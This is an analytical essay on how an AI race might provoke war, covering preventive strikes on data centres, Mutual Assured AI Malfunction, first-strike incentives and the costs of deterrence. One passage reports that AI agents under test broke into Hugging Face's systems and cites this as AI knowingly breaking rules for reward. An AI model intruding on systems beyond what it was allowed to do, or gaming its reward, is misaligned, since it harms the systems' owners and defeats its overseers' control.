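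A steady lag gives the weaker side no reason to attack, but it might have one if it expects the lag to widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that China's lag might widen to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow closely after American labs. If that is right, the United States could roughly double its lead by preventing Chinese labs from learning from American ones, and China could anticipate the shift.

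### Why a benchmark lead is not a military lead

Neither seven months nor 8 points translates into a chance of winning a war. Benchmarks measure how well a model performs set tasks, such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software. To gain a military advantage from a model, a state has to use it to design something, then build factories, buy the equipment and train its forces. Fearon observes that each of these steps involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree about what they want. By the time the leader had finished, a rival seven months behind would probably have had a comparable model for years, unless AI also shortened the later steps.

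States also differ in how well they put a new technology to use. The Modern War Institute cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad applications, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. A country's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than its ability to invent them. A state with a better system for using AI could therefore gain power even if its models stayed slightly behind on every benchmark.

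The military effect of a lead in AI would also be hard to observe. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington doubted the result. There would be no comparable sign that a rival's AI had crossed a decisive threshold, so two governments that agreed on every benchmark score could still disagree about their chances in a war.

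Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because software does not have to be manufactured. Weisiger thinks they are the most plausible area for AI to significantly outperform people, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Fearon concedes that a state could briefly make its conventional forces much stronger if its AI could find and remove every intrusion in its own systems and disable the enemy's command networks at the same time. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether an attacker could prepare it without the target noticing.

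## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

A government that expects a rival's AI to shift power against it could attack the AI programme and try to avoid a wider war. Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, writes that a shift in power can provoke a limited strike even if the rising state would not overtake its rival. He thinks this is most likely when the shift would take the rising state across an important military threshold, the clearest being the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AI has no such agreed threshold, so a government would have to judge when a programme was worth attacking.

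### From sabotage to strikes on data centres

RAND's Karl Mueller surveys the possible attacks in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker could hit data centres, chip factories, laboratories or the power supply. It could also tamper with the models, or threaten or kill the people who build and finance them. The methods range from sabotage too subtle for the victim to notice to long-range missiles.

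The United States would know who had bombed its data centres, because few states could do it and American sensors would detect the attack. But if someone secretly altered the data for a training run, the run's failure might look like an engineering error. Mueller expects threats of retaliation to have little effect on an attacker that thinks it can stay hidden, although an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. Cheap methods are hard to deter by defence alone, because a government has little reason not to try them, even if they will probably fail.

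In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. That war had begun for other reasons, so the strikes are weak evidence that a government would start a war over AI. Preventive strikes on Chinese data centres have also been discussed in Washington policy circles as a possible response to a surprise breakthrough that brings China close to AGI first.

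A limited attack can be worthwhile where war would not be. Suppose that peace without a shift in power is worth 5 to each side, that the shift would leave the declining side with 2 and the rising side with 8, and that both value nuclear war at −5. The declining side would never choose nuclear war to prevent the shift. But suppose sabotage costs it 0.1 and has an even chance of stopping the shift for good, unless it leads to nuclear war, which happens with probability *e*. The attempt is then worth

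−5*e* + (1 − *e*)(0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2) − 0.1,

which is more than 2 as long as *e* is below about 16 percent.

That tolerance for risk depends on how long the damage lasts. If the rival could recover in one period, successful sabotage would be worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 to the declining side, which would then accept at most about a 0.7 percent risk of nuclear war.

### When an attack is most likely

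Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI would tempt states to use force. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the published version of their study:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the available preventive strategies are
- how much those strategies cost
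- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The first three have counterparts in the bargaining models. The shift corresponds to the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, while effectiveness and cost determine what an attack is worth. The fourth concerns what the rising side would do with its power. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands by a stronger rival as a form of conflict, so a leader who expected blackmail but not invasion might still attack.

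They consider war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Even then, leaders would attack only if they thought force could prevent the shift in power without causing a general war that might destroy them. These two conditions are hard to meet together when the rival has nuclear weapons, because an attack large enough to stop a major AI programme is more likely to cause a general war, and a smaller one may only delay the programme.

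The incentive to attack also depends on how quickly AI spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If AGI took years to change the military balance, a state that was behind would have time to catch up and less reason to fear permanent weakness. It might not have that time if AI systems rapidly improved themselves and their military uses followed quickly.

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This finding also appears in the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In bargaining terms, a state with a temporary monopoly is the declining side, even though it is stronger, because its advantage will disappear when its rival catches up. It would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on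 a forecast. The state with the monopoly might also be able to use its AGI for the attack.

A state with a monopoly on AGI would still need a reason to fear its rival's AGI. Attacking would remain dangerous if the monopoly had not removed the rival's nuclear deterrent. If the deterrent were gone, the state would have a better opportunity to attack and a stronger motive, because the rival might restore its deterrent by developing AGI later.

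### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) propose using the possibility of sabotage to keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

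The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. But under MAIM, a state would sabotage its rival in response to a build-up, rather than retaliate after an attack. MAIM is therefore a threat of limited preventive attack, meant to stop the shift in power from starting. It relies on the result that, when a shift in power is chosen, the rising side will not invest if its rival can see the investment and credibly threaten to attack in response.

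The threat may be credible but too weak to deter. Suppose, with the values above, that investing costs the rising side 0.8 and that sabotage carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. If the rising side expects sabotage that works with probability *q*, investing is worth

−0.8 + 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × (8 − 3*q*).

This is less than the 5 it gets from not investing only if *q* is above about 0.54. The declining side, however, is willing to carry out the sabotage at much lower values of *q*. The rising side can offer it concessions to hold back, but can hand over at most the current period's unit now, which would make holding back worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining side. The table shows what happens when both sides know all these numbers.

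| Chance that sabotage works | Rising side | Declining side |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Builds and pays nothing extra | Does not attack |
| 0.16 to 0.44 | Builds and pays its rival to hold back | Accepts the payment |
| 0.44 to 0.54 | Builds | Sabotages the project |
| Above 0.54 | Does not build | Has nothing to attack |

In the third row, the declining side attacks even though neither side is mistaken about anything. At *q* = 0.5, a deal that gave the declining side 3 and the rising side 6.2 would be better for both than building and sabotage. But most of the declining side's 3 would have to come later, when the rising side would have no reason to provide it.

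MAIM also depends on AI programmes remaining vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash instead suggest spreading computing across hardened and redundant data centres, so that a few strikes could not stop a programme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. In the example, protection that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 0.6 to 0.5 would remove the deterrent and bring on an attack, while protection that cut it to 0.3 would prevent the attack but let the shift in power go ahead.

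### Objections to MAIM and possible replies

Deterrence requires the rising side to know what would trigger an attack, but no single event marks the start of a bid for dominance, because the same model can have commercial and military uses. Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers to clarify which projects would be destabilising and how their responses would escalate. That would help, but Mueller points out that an explicit red line lets an opponent go right up to it safely, while a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and have often failed to carry out such threats.

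The declining side must also be able to see the project in time to act. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that much AI progress is embedded in data, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders cannot easily assess it. Hendrycks and colleagues look to espionage and inspections for this information. Spies may learn a great deal from companies with thousands of employees, but the faster AI research goes, the sooner their reports will be out of date.

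Even a visible programme may be hard to disable. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it difficult to attack effectively. Keeping it vulnerable to reassure China would be physically and politically hard, because private companies own most of it. A supporter of MAIM could reply that the largest training runs still need vast amounts of electricity and many chips working together, and that delaying them might be enough. This reply is weaker if the decisive advance is a new algorithm that can run at many smaller sites.

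If the rival's project recovers quickly, the declining side can sabotage it again, but each attempt carries a risk. At a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war per attempt, twenty attempts would have a combined chance of almost 10 percent. The rival would also learn from each attack how to protect itself.

To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. But the lower death toll would also make a limited strike more tempting, so a data centre's owner might prefer to build near a city. Mueller observes that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more credible, because an attack on those targets would be more likely to escalate.

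Retaliating in kind may not deter the attacker either. Drawing on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early commentary on MAIM, Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If each side wrecked the other's AI programme, the leader would lose more. The leader would have to threaten something worse than equal damage, such as a wider military response, and its rival might doubt that it would risk one over a failed training run. This makes the lagging side's threat of sabotage more credible, but also harder for the leader to prevent from being carried out.

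*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. Those measures would need another way to overcome the commitment problem. Under MAIM, the declining side does not have to trust a promise, because it keeps its own means of stopping the rising side. This advantage exists only if sabotage is effective, timely and unlikely to escalate, and nobody has shown that it would be all three against a major AI power.

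### Whether states would risk war

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung give several reasons in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* to doubt that governments would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, the three writers also find it hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. The works they cite on this point include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

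However, Rendall and his co-authors think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, where a crisis could turn into war even if neither government had planned a preventive attack.

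The usual argument for racing to superintelligence implies that a race would carry a serious risk of war. People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first often assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival above everything else. If both assumptions are true, China should see an American lead as a threat to its survival and consider attacking before it is too late. If Chinese leaders do not share these assumptions, the risk falls, but the case for thinking that China is racing for dominance also weakens.

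These forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Rendall and his co-authors expect restraint while superintelligence seems like science fiction, and more danger once it is evidently approaching. Burdette and Demelash also think the danger is greatest when governments hold beliefs about AGI that few may hold yet. The pessimistic argument is about what would follow if those beliefs were widespread. None of these forecasts is based on a record of attacks meant to stop an AI programme, so each is a judgement about what governments would do in unfamiliar circumstances.

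The declining side might also have a better option than attacking. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and then try to use the technology better. Sabotaging their research would interrupt the work China hoped to copy, so China would have more reason to spy than to attack. Waiting to copy is less attractive if the leader can prevent it or if the first state to reach AGI gains an immediate advantage.

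RAND has studied such decisions in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a sequence of these exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led participants in discussing a crisis that threatened American national or economic security and signalled further AI advances. Participants who thought that the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits the prediction that beliefs about the technology affect willingness to take risks. However, participants did not face the consequences of their choices, and people already inclined to aggressive policies may be quicker to believe in such an advantage.

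### Whether better knowledge would reduce the danger

Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and what they intend. Governments that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and build up in response, and they may come to think that striking early is safer than falling behind. She therefore thinks that fast but reasonably open development could be more stable than slow, secret development. Rivals could judge each other's progress from published evaluations and by tracking computing power and the energy use of data centres. AGI might later help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

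The openness Kreps proposes works if states attack because they misread each other. Under the commitment account, though, the declining side may have read its rival correctly. If AGI will soon leave it at the rival's mercy, it will learn from openness that the danger is real and how much time it has left. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems plainly right, but it may make those who are convinced more willing to attack.

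The running example shows when each diagnosis applies. War leaves 8 of the 10 units, the rising side makes the offers, and the declining side attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.53. Suppose both sides think there is a 30 percent chance that AI will cut that chance of winning to 0.2 and a 70 percent chance that it will change nothing. The expected chance of winning is then 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the declining side attacks. If both sides could learn the truth beforehand, war would be less likely, as Kreps expects, because it would follow only in the 30 percent of cases where the shift was real.

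If the chance of the large shift is instead 10 percent, the expected chance of winning is 0.56, and the declining side holds back. If the truth came out first, war would break out in the 10 percent of cases where the shift was real, so better knowledge would raise the risk of war from zero to 10 percent. Better knowledge reduces the danger when fear of AI is enough to cause an attack, but increases it when the declining side was holding back because it was uncertain. According to a RAND analysis summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might likewise intensify the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

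Leaders act on what they believe, so an imaginary shift in power can lead to an attack as easily as a real one. Mueller argues that, for deterrence, the true rate of progress towards AGI matters less than what decision-makers expect. If Fearon is right that AGI would not remove a nuclear deterrent, a government that attacked because it feared losing its deterrent would be mistaken. The attacker would think it faced a commitment problem, because its rival would seem about to become dominant and unable to promise restraint. By Powell's test it would be an information problem, because the attack would not have happened if both sides had known the facts.

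If a government is right that AGI would remove the deterrent, correcting its other errors would not remove its motive to attack. Only a credible limit on the shift in power, or on how that power is used, would help. Whether the danger comes from misperception or a commitment problem therefore depends partly on whether AGI would remove the deterrent, which is still unsettled.

Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival feels insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, since companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them and more influence over what people believe. China would also have reason to distrust modest official claims, because a government in the lead would want its rivals to think that AI mattered little for military power, whether or not it believed this.

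## First-strike advantage and the fear of surprise attack

A government that attacks a rival's AI programme to prevent a distant shift in power can choose when to act. In a crisis, it may think it has no time to wait because it believes its rival is about to attack. Attacking first for this reason is called pre-emption. The motive is first-strike advantage, which is how much a side improves its chance of winning by attacking first instead of second. If this advantage is large enough, two fully informed sides may be unable to keep any settlement, even when the balance of power between them is not shifting.

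Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. In many repeated dealings, the threat of later retaliation can discourage cheating, but expecting to meet again does not help here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

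### When no division is safe

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, so B wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first. Striking first is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B, and each side will keep the peace only if its share is at least that large. These minimum shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no division leaves both sides content to wait.

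In general, write *p*<sub>f</sub> for A's chance of winning if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> for its chance if it strikes second. A needs at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will concede up to *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No peaceful division can last if

*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

In this example, the first-strike advantage is 0.3 and the combined cost of war is only 0.2, so no peaceful division satisfies both sides. If war instead costs each side 0.2, or 0.4 combined, A will accept as little as 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.6, so both sides will accept any division that gives A a share in that range.

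Even when the condition holds, some deals would be better for both sides than war, because only one side can strike first. If A strikes first, it can expect 0.6 of the prize and B can expect 0.2, so both would prefer a deal that gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. But B could get 0.5 by striking before A, so it would not keep to that deal. As Powell points out, a bargaining range still exists in such cases, but the sides cannot commit themselves to any deal within it.

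"Offensive advantage" also has two other senses, and neither creates this problem. In the first, attacking costs less than defending. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.55 whoever starts, and attacking would cost either side 0.05. A will then accept as little as 0.5, and B will concede up to 0.6. This range is narrower than it would be if attacking cost 0.1, but some range remains as long as attacking costs something. In the second, a new weapon makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. That could help keep the peace, since a government that cares most about survival will find war less attractive. Faster and more decisive AI weapons would therefore not by themselves give anyone a reason to strike first.

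Fearon doubts that first-strike advantage often causes war by eliminating every workable deal. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not conclude that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. They had all lived at peace with the same military technology until then. They also became concerned about striking first only late in the crisis, and they weighed that concern against the political drawbacks of appearing to be the aggressor.

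He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range of settlements both sides prefer to war. If war costs each side 0.1 and neither gains by striking first, the range is 0.2 wide. If each side then overrates its own chance of winning by 0.05, a range of 0.1 remains and they can still settle. A first-strike advantage of 0.15 would shrink the original range to 0.05, and the same mistakes would then eliminate it.

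One of Fearon's reasons for doubt would be weaker for a new technology. Years of peace between two countries are evidence that they can live with the weapons they have, but would be much weaker evidence that they could live with an AI system that had just found a way to disable one side's defences.

### How waiting shifts power

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage can defeat a bargain in the same way as an expected shift in power. A side that bargains gives its rival the next opportunity to strike, which lowers its own chance of winning even though neither side has built or lost a weapon.

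In a crisis the next chance to move may come within days, so the sides discount the future very little between moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, lasting peace is again worth 100 and victory in war 80. With the odds above, B can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from striking now. If B waits, A will be able to strike first, which is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to A. B could then receive at most today's unit plus 0.99 × (100 − 56), or 44.56. This is less than 48, so B strikes. A would also strike if it had the first move, because striking is worth 56 to it and waiting at most 52.48.

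Under Powell's condition, if the sides are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, war is certain once the first-strike advantage exceeds 25 percentage points. The same threshold applies to other sudden shifts in power.

A rising side can slow its growth or compensate its rival while still weak. But when power shifts because one side passes up a chance to strike first, there may be little that either side can hand over before the other gets its chance. Reducing the first-strike advantage itself is then more promising.

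### Can fear of attack feed on itself?

So far, each side has struck because it would gain from surprise. A side might also strike only because it fears that the other will. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined whether such fears could multiply between two rational players who understood their situation, with each afraid of what the other's fear would lead it to do.

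In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. Either could then shoot in what he regards as self-defence.

Schelling turns this into a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace. But there is some chance *P*, known to both sides, that a side will attack when it should not, through error or irrationality, or because it secretly prefers war.

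A side that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − *P* and −*h* with probability *P*. A side that attacks gets *h* if its rival was holding back and 0 otherwise. Holding back is therefore better if

(1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*,

which simplifies to *P* < 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5 and *P* is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Only a *P* above 0.5 would make attack the better choice. If *h* is 0.9, a *P* above 0.1 is enough.

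Schelling found that the two sides' fears do not compound each other in this game. If *P* is below the threshold for both sides, neither has reason to attack, and each can see that the other has none, so the only danger left is *P* itself. If *P* is above the threshold for even one side, that side attacks, and its rival, foreseeing this, attacks as well. This result qualifies a common account of pre-emption, found for instance in Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005), in which the incentive to pre-empt quickly creates a spiral of expectations that ends with one side attacking. Calculating players who know the numbers either stay at peace with a known risk or go to war immediately, without a gradual spiral.

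Whether better knowledge would prevent the war depends on what *P* represents. If it represents doubt about the rival's aims, the problem is a lack of information, and two sides that learned they both preferred peace would have no reason to fight. If it represents a risk of accidental or unauthorised attack that both sides estimate correctly, learning more about each other's aims would not help. If *h* is above 1, each side prefers a successful surprise attack to peace, so it would attack even if it were certain its rival would not. This last case is close to Fearon's condition and is purely a commitment problem.

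Peaceful sides could also both attack only because each expects the other to. With *P* at zero and *h* at 0.5, a side that is sure its rival will attack does better to attack too, since it gets 0 instead of −0.5. Schelling assumes that rational players would avoid this outcome when both can see that peace is best for each. He adds that if they could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree informally not to attack, and neither would have an incentive to cheat.

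Small differences in what the sides know can make such coordination harder. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish predatory motives for conflict from pre-emptive ones. In their model, weapons always help keep the peace under complete information, but not always when the players assess their situation differently. According to the paper's later version, adding weapons can then make cooperation easier at some levels of armament and harder at others. One plausible reason is that a larger arsenal makes its owner a less inviting target but also leaves the other side worse off if it waits and the owner attacks.

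### Nervousness and false alarms

Fear multiplies if it directly changes how likely a side is to attack, rather than being one factor in a deliberate choice. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5 percent plus half of its rival's chance. Each side's fear then raises the other's chance of attacking until both chances reach 10 percent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance, both reach 50 percent. Schelling thought this described frightened people better than rational ones, but he found that warning systems could produce a similar effect between rational sides.

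A government has to decide how much evidence of an incoming attack it needs before responding. If it requires less, it is less likely to be caught by surprise but more likely to attack because of a false alarm. A government therefore has reason to accept weaker evidence when the danger of attack rises. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same.

Both sides would be safer if they agreed to require more evidence before acting, but the agreement would be hard to enforce. It would have to cover rules for a future emergency, such as how long to wait for confirmation, which an inspector could not see by examining the equipment. A breach might be discovered only after it had caused a war. In Schelling's model, the sides can end up with the same excessive risk whether or not each can see how the other has set its system, so the problem does not depend on secrecy.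 Even when a war starts with a false alarm, the sides' willingness to act on weak evidence can result from a commitment problem.

### Where AI could reward the first strike

Cyberattack is the most immediate way AI could raise the value of striking first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI could improve cyber defence but also threaten nuclear command and control in new ways. Disabling a command network for a few hours might be enough if the attacker could destroy the forces that depended on it in that time.

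In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident shows that AI systems can carry out a real, large-scale intrusion. It is weaker evidence that they could disable a military network, which may be isolated from the internet, exactly when an attacker needed it disabled.

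The incident also bears on Schelling's *P*. Rendall and his co-authors cite it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. If such AI agents attacked a foreign command system in a crisis, the victim might not believe that the attack was unauthorized. Schelling notes a related danger, which the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns had studied, that a third party could provoke a war between two others through an act whose author is unclear. Many cyberattacks would fit that description.

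A cyber advantage usually depends on the victim's ignorance. Rendall and his co-authors describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems, so both sides expect to do well. The intruder cannot reveal its access to win better terms, because the victim would then fix the flaw. If both sides knew everything, the victim would already have the information it needed to make that repair, and much of the first-strike advantage would disappear. A war that began this way would therefore result in good part from private information. By contrast, a large data centre within range of an enemy's missiles remains vulnerable even when its owner knows about the danger.

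Nuclear retaliation normally keeps Fearon's condition from holding. A first-strike advantage cannot exceed 1, so if war would cost each side more than half the value of the prize, some division is always safe. A disarming strike could change this, because it would raise the attacker's odds and also spare it most of the losses. For a simple case, let each side be able to disarm the other with probability *q* if it strikes first. It then wins the prize for a cost of 0.1. If the strike fails, it loses the prize and suffers retaliation worth another 2. No division is safe if

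2*q* − 1 > 2[0.1 + 2(1 − *q*)],

which requires *q* to be above about 0.87. Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike so reliable, since countermeasures should keep enough submarines and mobile launchers hidden.

Leaders might still believe that it could. Rendall and his co-authors observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to act in a crisis. One side's mistake could also lead the other to attack. If A mistakenly thinks its submarines are exposed and may launch early, B has good reason to fear A. In Schelling's game, A's error raises the *P* that B faces. If *P* rises above B's threshold, B will attack unless A's error is corrected first.

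AI could also leave governments less time to decide. Rendall and his co-authors expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and to leave policymakers handling large amounts of AI-generated data under pressure. Suppose, for example, that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is also one in ten thousand, about half of all alarms are false. A government with an hour to check might find out whether an alarm was real, while one with two minutes might have to act on the alarm alone.

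AI might make warnings of attack more accurate. Rendall and his co-authors grant that delegating decisions to AI could also make those decisions more rational, but systems that fall short of superintelligence could overlook things people grasp intuitively. Greater accuracy would not necessarily reduce the risk. Schelling points out that some improvements to warning systems could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

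### What makes it safer to wait

Schelling's main remedy is to protect the forces that would retaliate. A balance is stable only if neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He calculates that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Hiding, dispersing or sheltering weapons can therefore deter an attack better than building more of them. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling also argues for forces that would not launch an attack at the first warning.

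Dispersed computing could do the same for armed forces that rely on AI. Suppose each side runs its forces from one data centre, which an attacker has an 80 percent chance of disabling, and losing all its computing cuts a side's chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent. A side then has a 74 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 26 percent chance if its opponent does. If each side instead has five sites, any one of which can run its forces, the chance of losing them all is about 33 percent. The first-strike advantage falls from 48 percentage points to just under 20, which is barely small enough for a deal to hold if the damage from war to each side equals a tenth of the value of what is in dispute.

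The calculation assumes that each site survives or fails independently, which is more realistic for missile attacks than for cyberattacks. If the sites run the same software, and there is a 40 percent chance that one flaw would disable them all, adding sites cannot reduce the advantage below 24 points. Backups would then help only if they lacked the flaw, for example because they ran different software or let people command the forces without AI.

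Protecting data centres in this way conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on AI programmes remaining vulnerable to sabotage. If a country uses the same data centres to train new models and run its defences, their vulnerability discourages it from seeking dominance but also gives rivals more to gain from a surprise attack. Using separate sites for training and defence would reduce this problem, but rivals would need to be able to tell them apart.

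Slower procedures, such as a rule that officials must confirm an alarm through a second source, reduce the risk of attacking by mistake. But they are safe for a government only if its forces can survive an attack during the delay. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes will be reluctant to adopt such a rule and may abandon it in a crisis. Survivable forces deter attack and also give a government less reason to break a promise to wait.

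A side can even gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its rival. Let *h* be 1.5, so that both sides prefer a successful surprise attack to peace. Each then attacks, and both get 0. If an attack achieves surprise only half the time and otherwise brings 0, its average payoff is 0.75, and both sides will hold back as long as *P* is below 0.25. Schelling concludes that a rich state might sensibly pay to improve its rival's warning system. A modern equivalent might be to tell a rival about flaws in the rival's nuclear command software, although the state that did so would lose a means of spying.

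Such help works only if the rival believes the state has not kept other ways in. Hardening one's own forces doesn't require this trust, but a government must keep paying for it as long as the rivalry lasts.

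## When keeping the peace costs more than fighting

Forces that can survive an attack make it safer to wait, but both sides have to pay for them every year. If this costs enough, both may prefer a single war to an endless armed peace. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism because it needs no shift in relative power. It can lead to war even when the two sides are equally strong, expect to remain so, and know everything about each other.

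Many bargaining models leave out this possibility because they include the destruction caused by war but not the cost of weapons, which the sides have to pay even if they stay at peace.

### The price of deterrence

Suppose in the running example that each side has an even chance of winning a war and they split each period's unit equally. Peace without weapons would be worth 5 to each side, and war is worth 4. But a side with no weapons would be easy to conquer, so each spends part of its half on arms. If each spends 0.05 per period, it keeps 0.45, worth 4.5 in all, which is still better than war. If each has to spend 0.15, it keeps 0.35, worth 3.5, and war is better. War becomes the better option when each side has to spend more than 0.1 per period on arms.

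Above the threshold, no side payment can prevent war. When each side spends 0.15 per period on arms, peace is worth 7 to the two sides together and war is worth 8. If one side paid its rival 0.05 per period to bring the rival up to 4, it would be left with 3 and would attack. A loan would not help either, because the shortfall recurs every period. Both sides would be better off disarmed, with 5 each, but neither can rely on the other to stay disarmed.

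Powell gives a more general version. Two states own resources that yield 1 per period between them. State 1 receives *r*<sub>1</sub>, spends *m*<sub>1</sub> of it on its forces and consumes the rest, so a lasting peace is worth (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − *δ*) to it. If it attacks, it still consumes *r*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub> while the fighting lasts. It then wins with probability *p*, takes over everything that survives, and spends nothing more on arms. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, attacking is worth

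*r*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub> + *pδ*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *δ*).

A state that decides to attack can also rearm for the purpose while its rival still has only its peacetime forces. Write *p*<sub>f</sub> for state 1's chance of winning if it does this, and *p*<sub>s</sub> for its chance if state 2 does. When both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if

*d* < *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *d*)(*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>).

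If rearming for an attack brings no advantage, the last term is zero, and war follows when the two states together spend a larger fraction of the resources on arms in each period than war would destroy. In the running example war destroys a fifth, so the threshold is again 0.1 for each side. If the attacker could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, the last term would be 0.08, and the threshold would fall to 0.06.

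The running example takes the level of spending as given. In Powell's model the states choose it, and in a peaceful equilibrium each spends just enough to make its rival indifferent between attacking and leaving things as they are. A state that spent less would save money, but its rival would then prefer to attack.

President Eisenhower considered this kind of calculation in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that the United States would have to stay ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could expect to suffer. He feared that if this expense went on indefinitely, it would drive the country to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". The government might then have to ask whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but worried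 about paying for it. The letter shows that a leader can think this way, but Eisenhower did not attack. The Soviet arsenal was also growing, so an expected shift in power was part of the problem.

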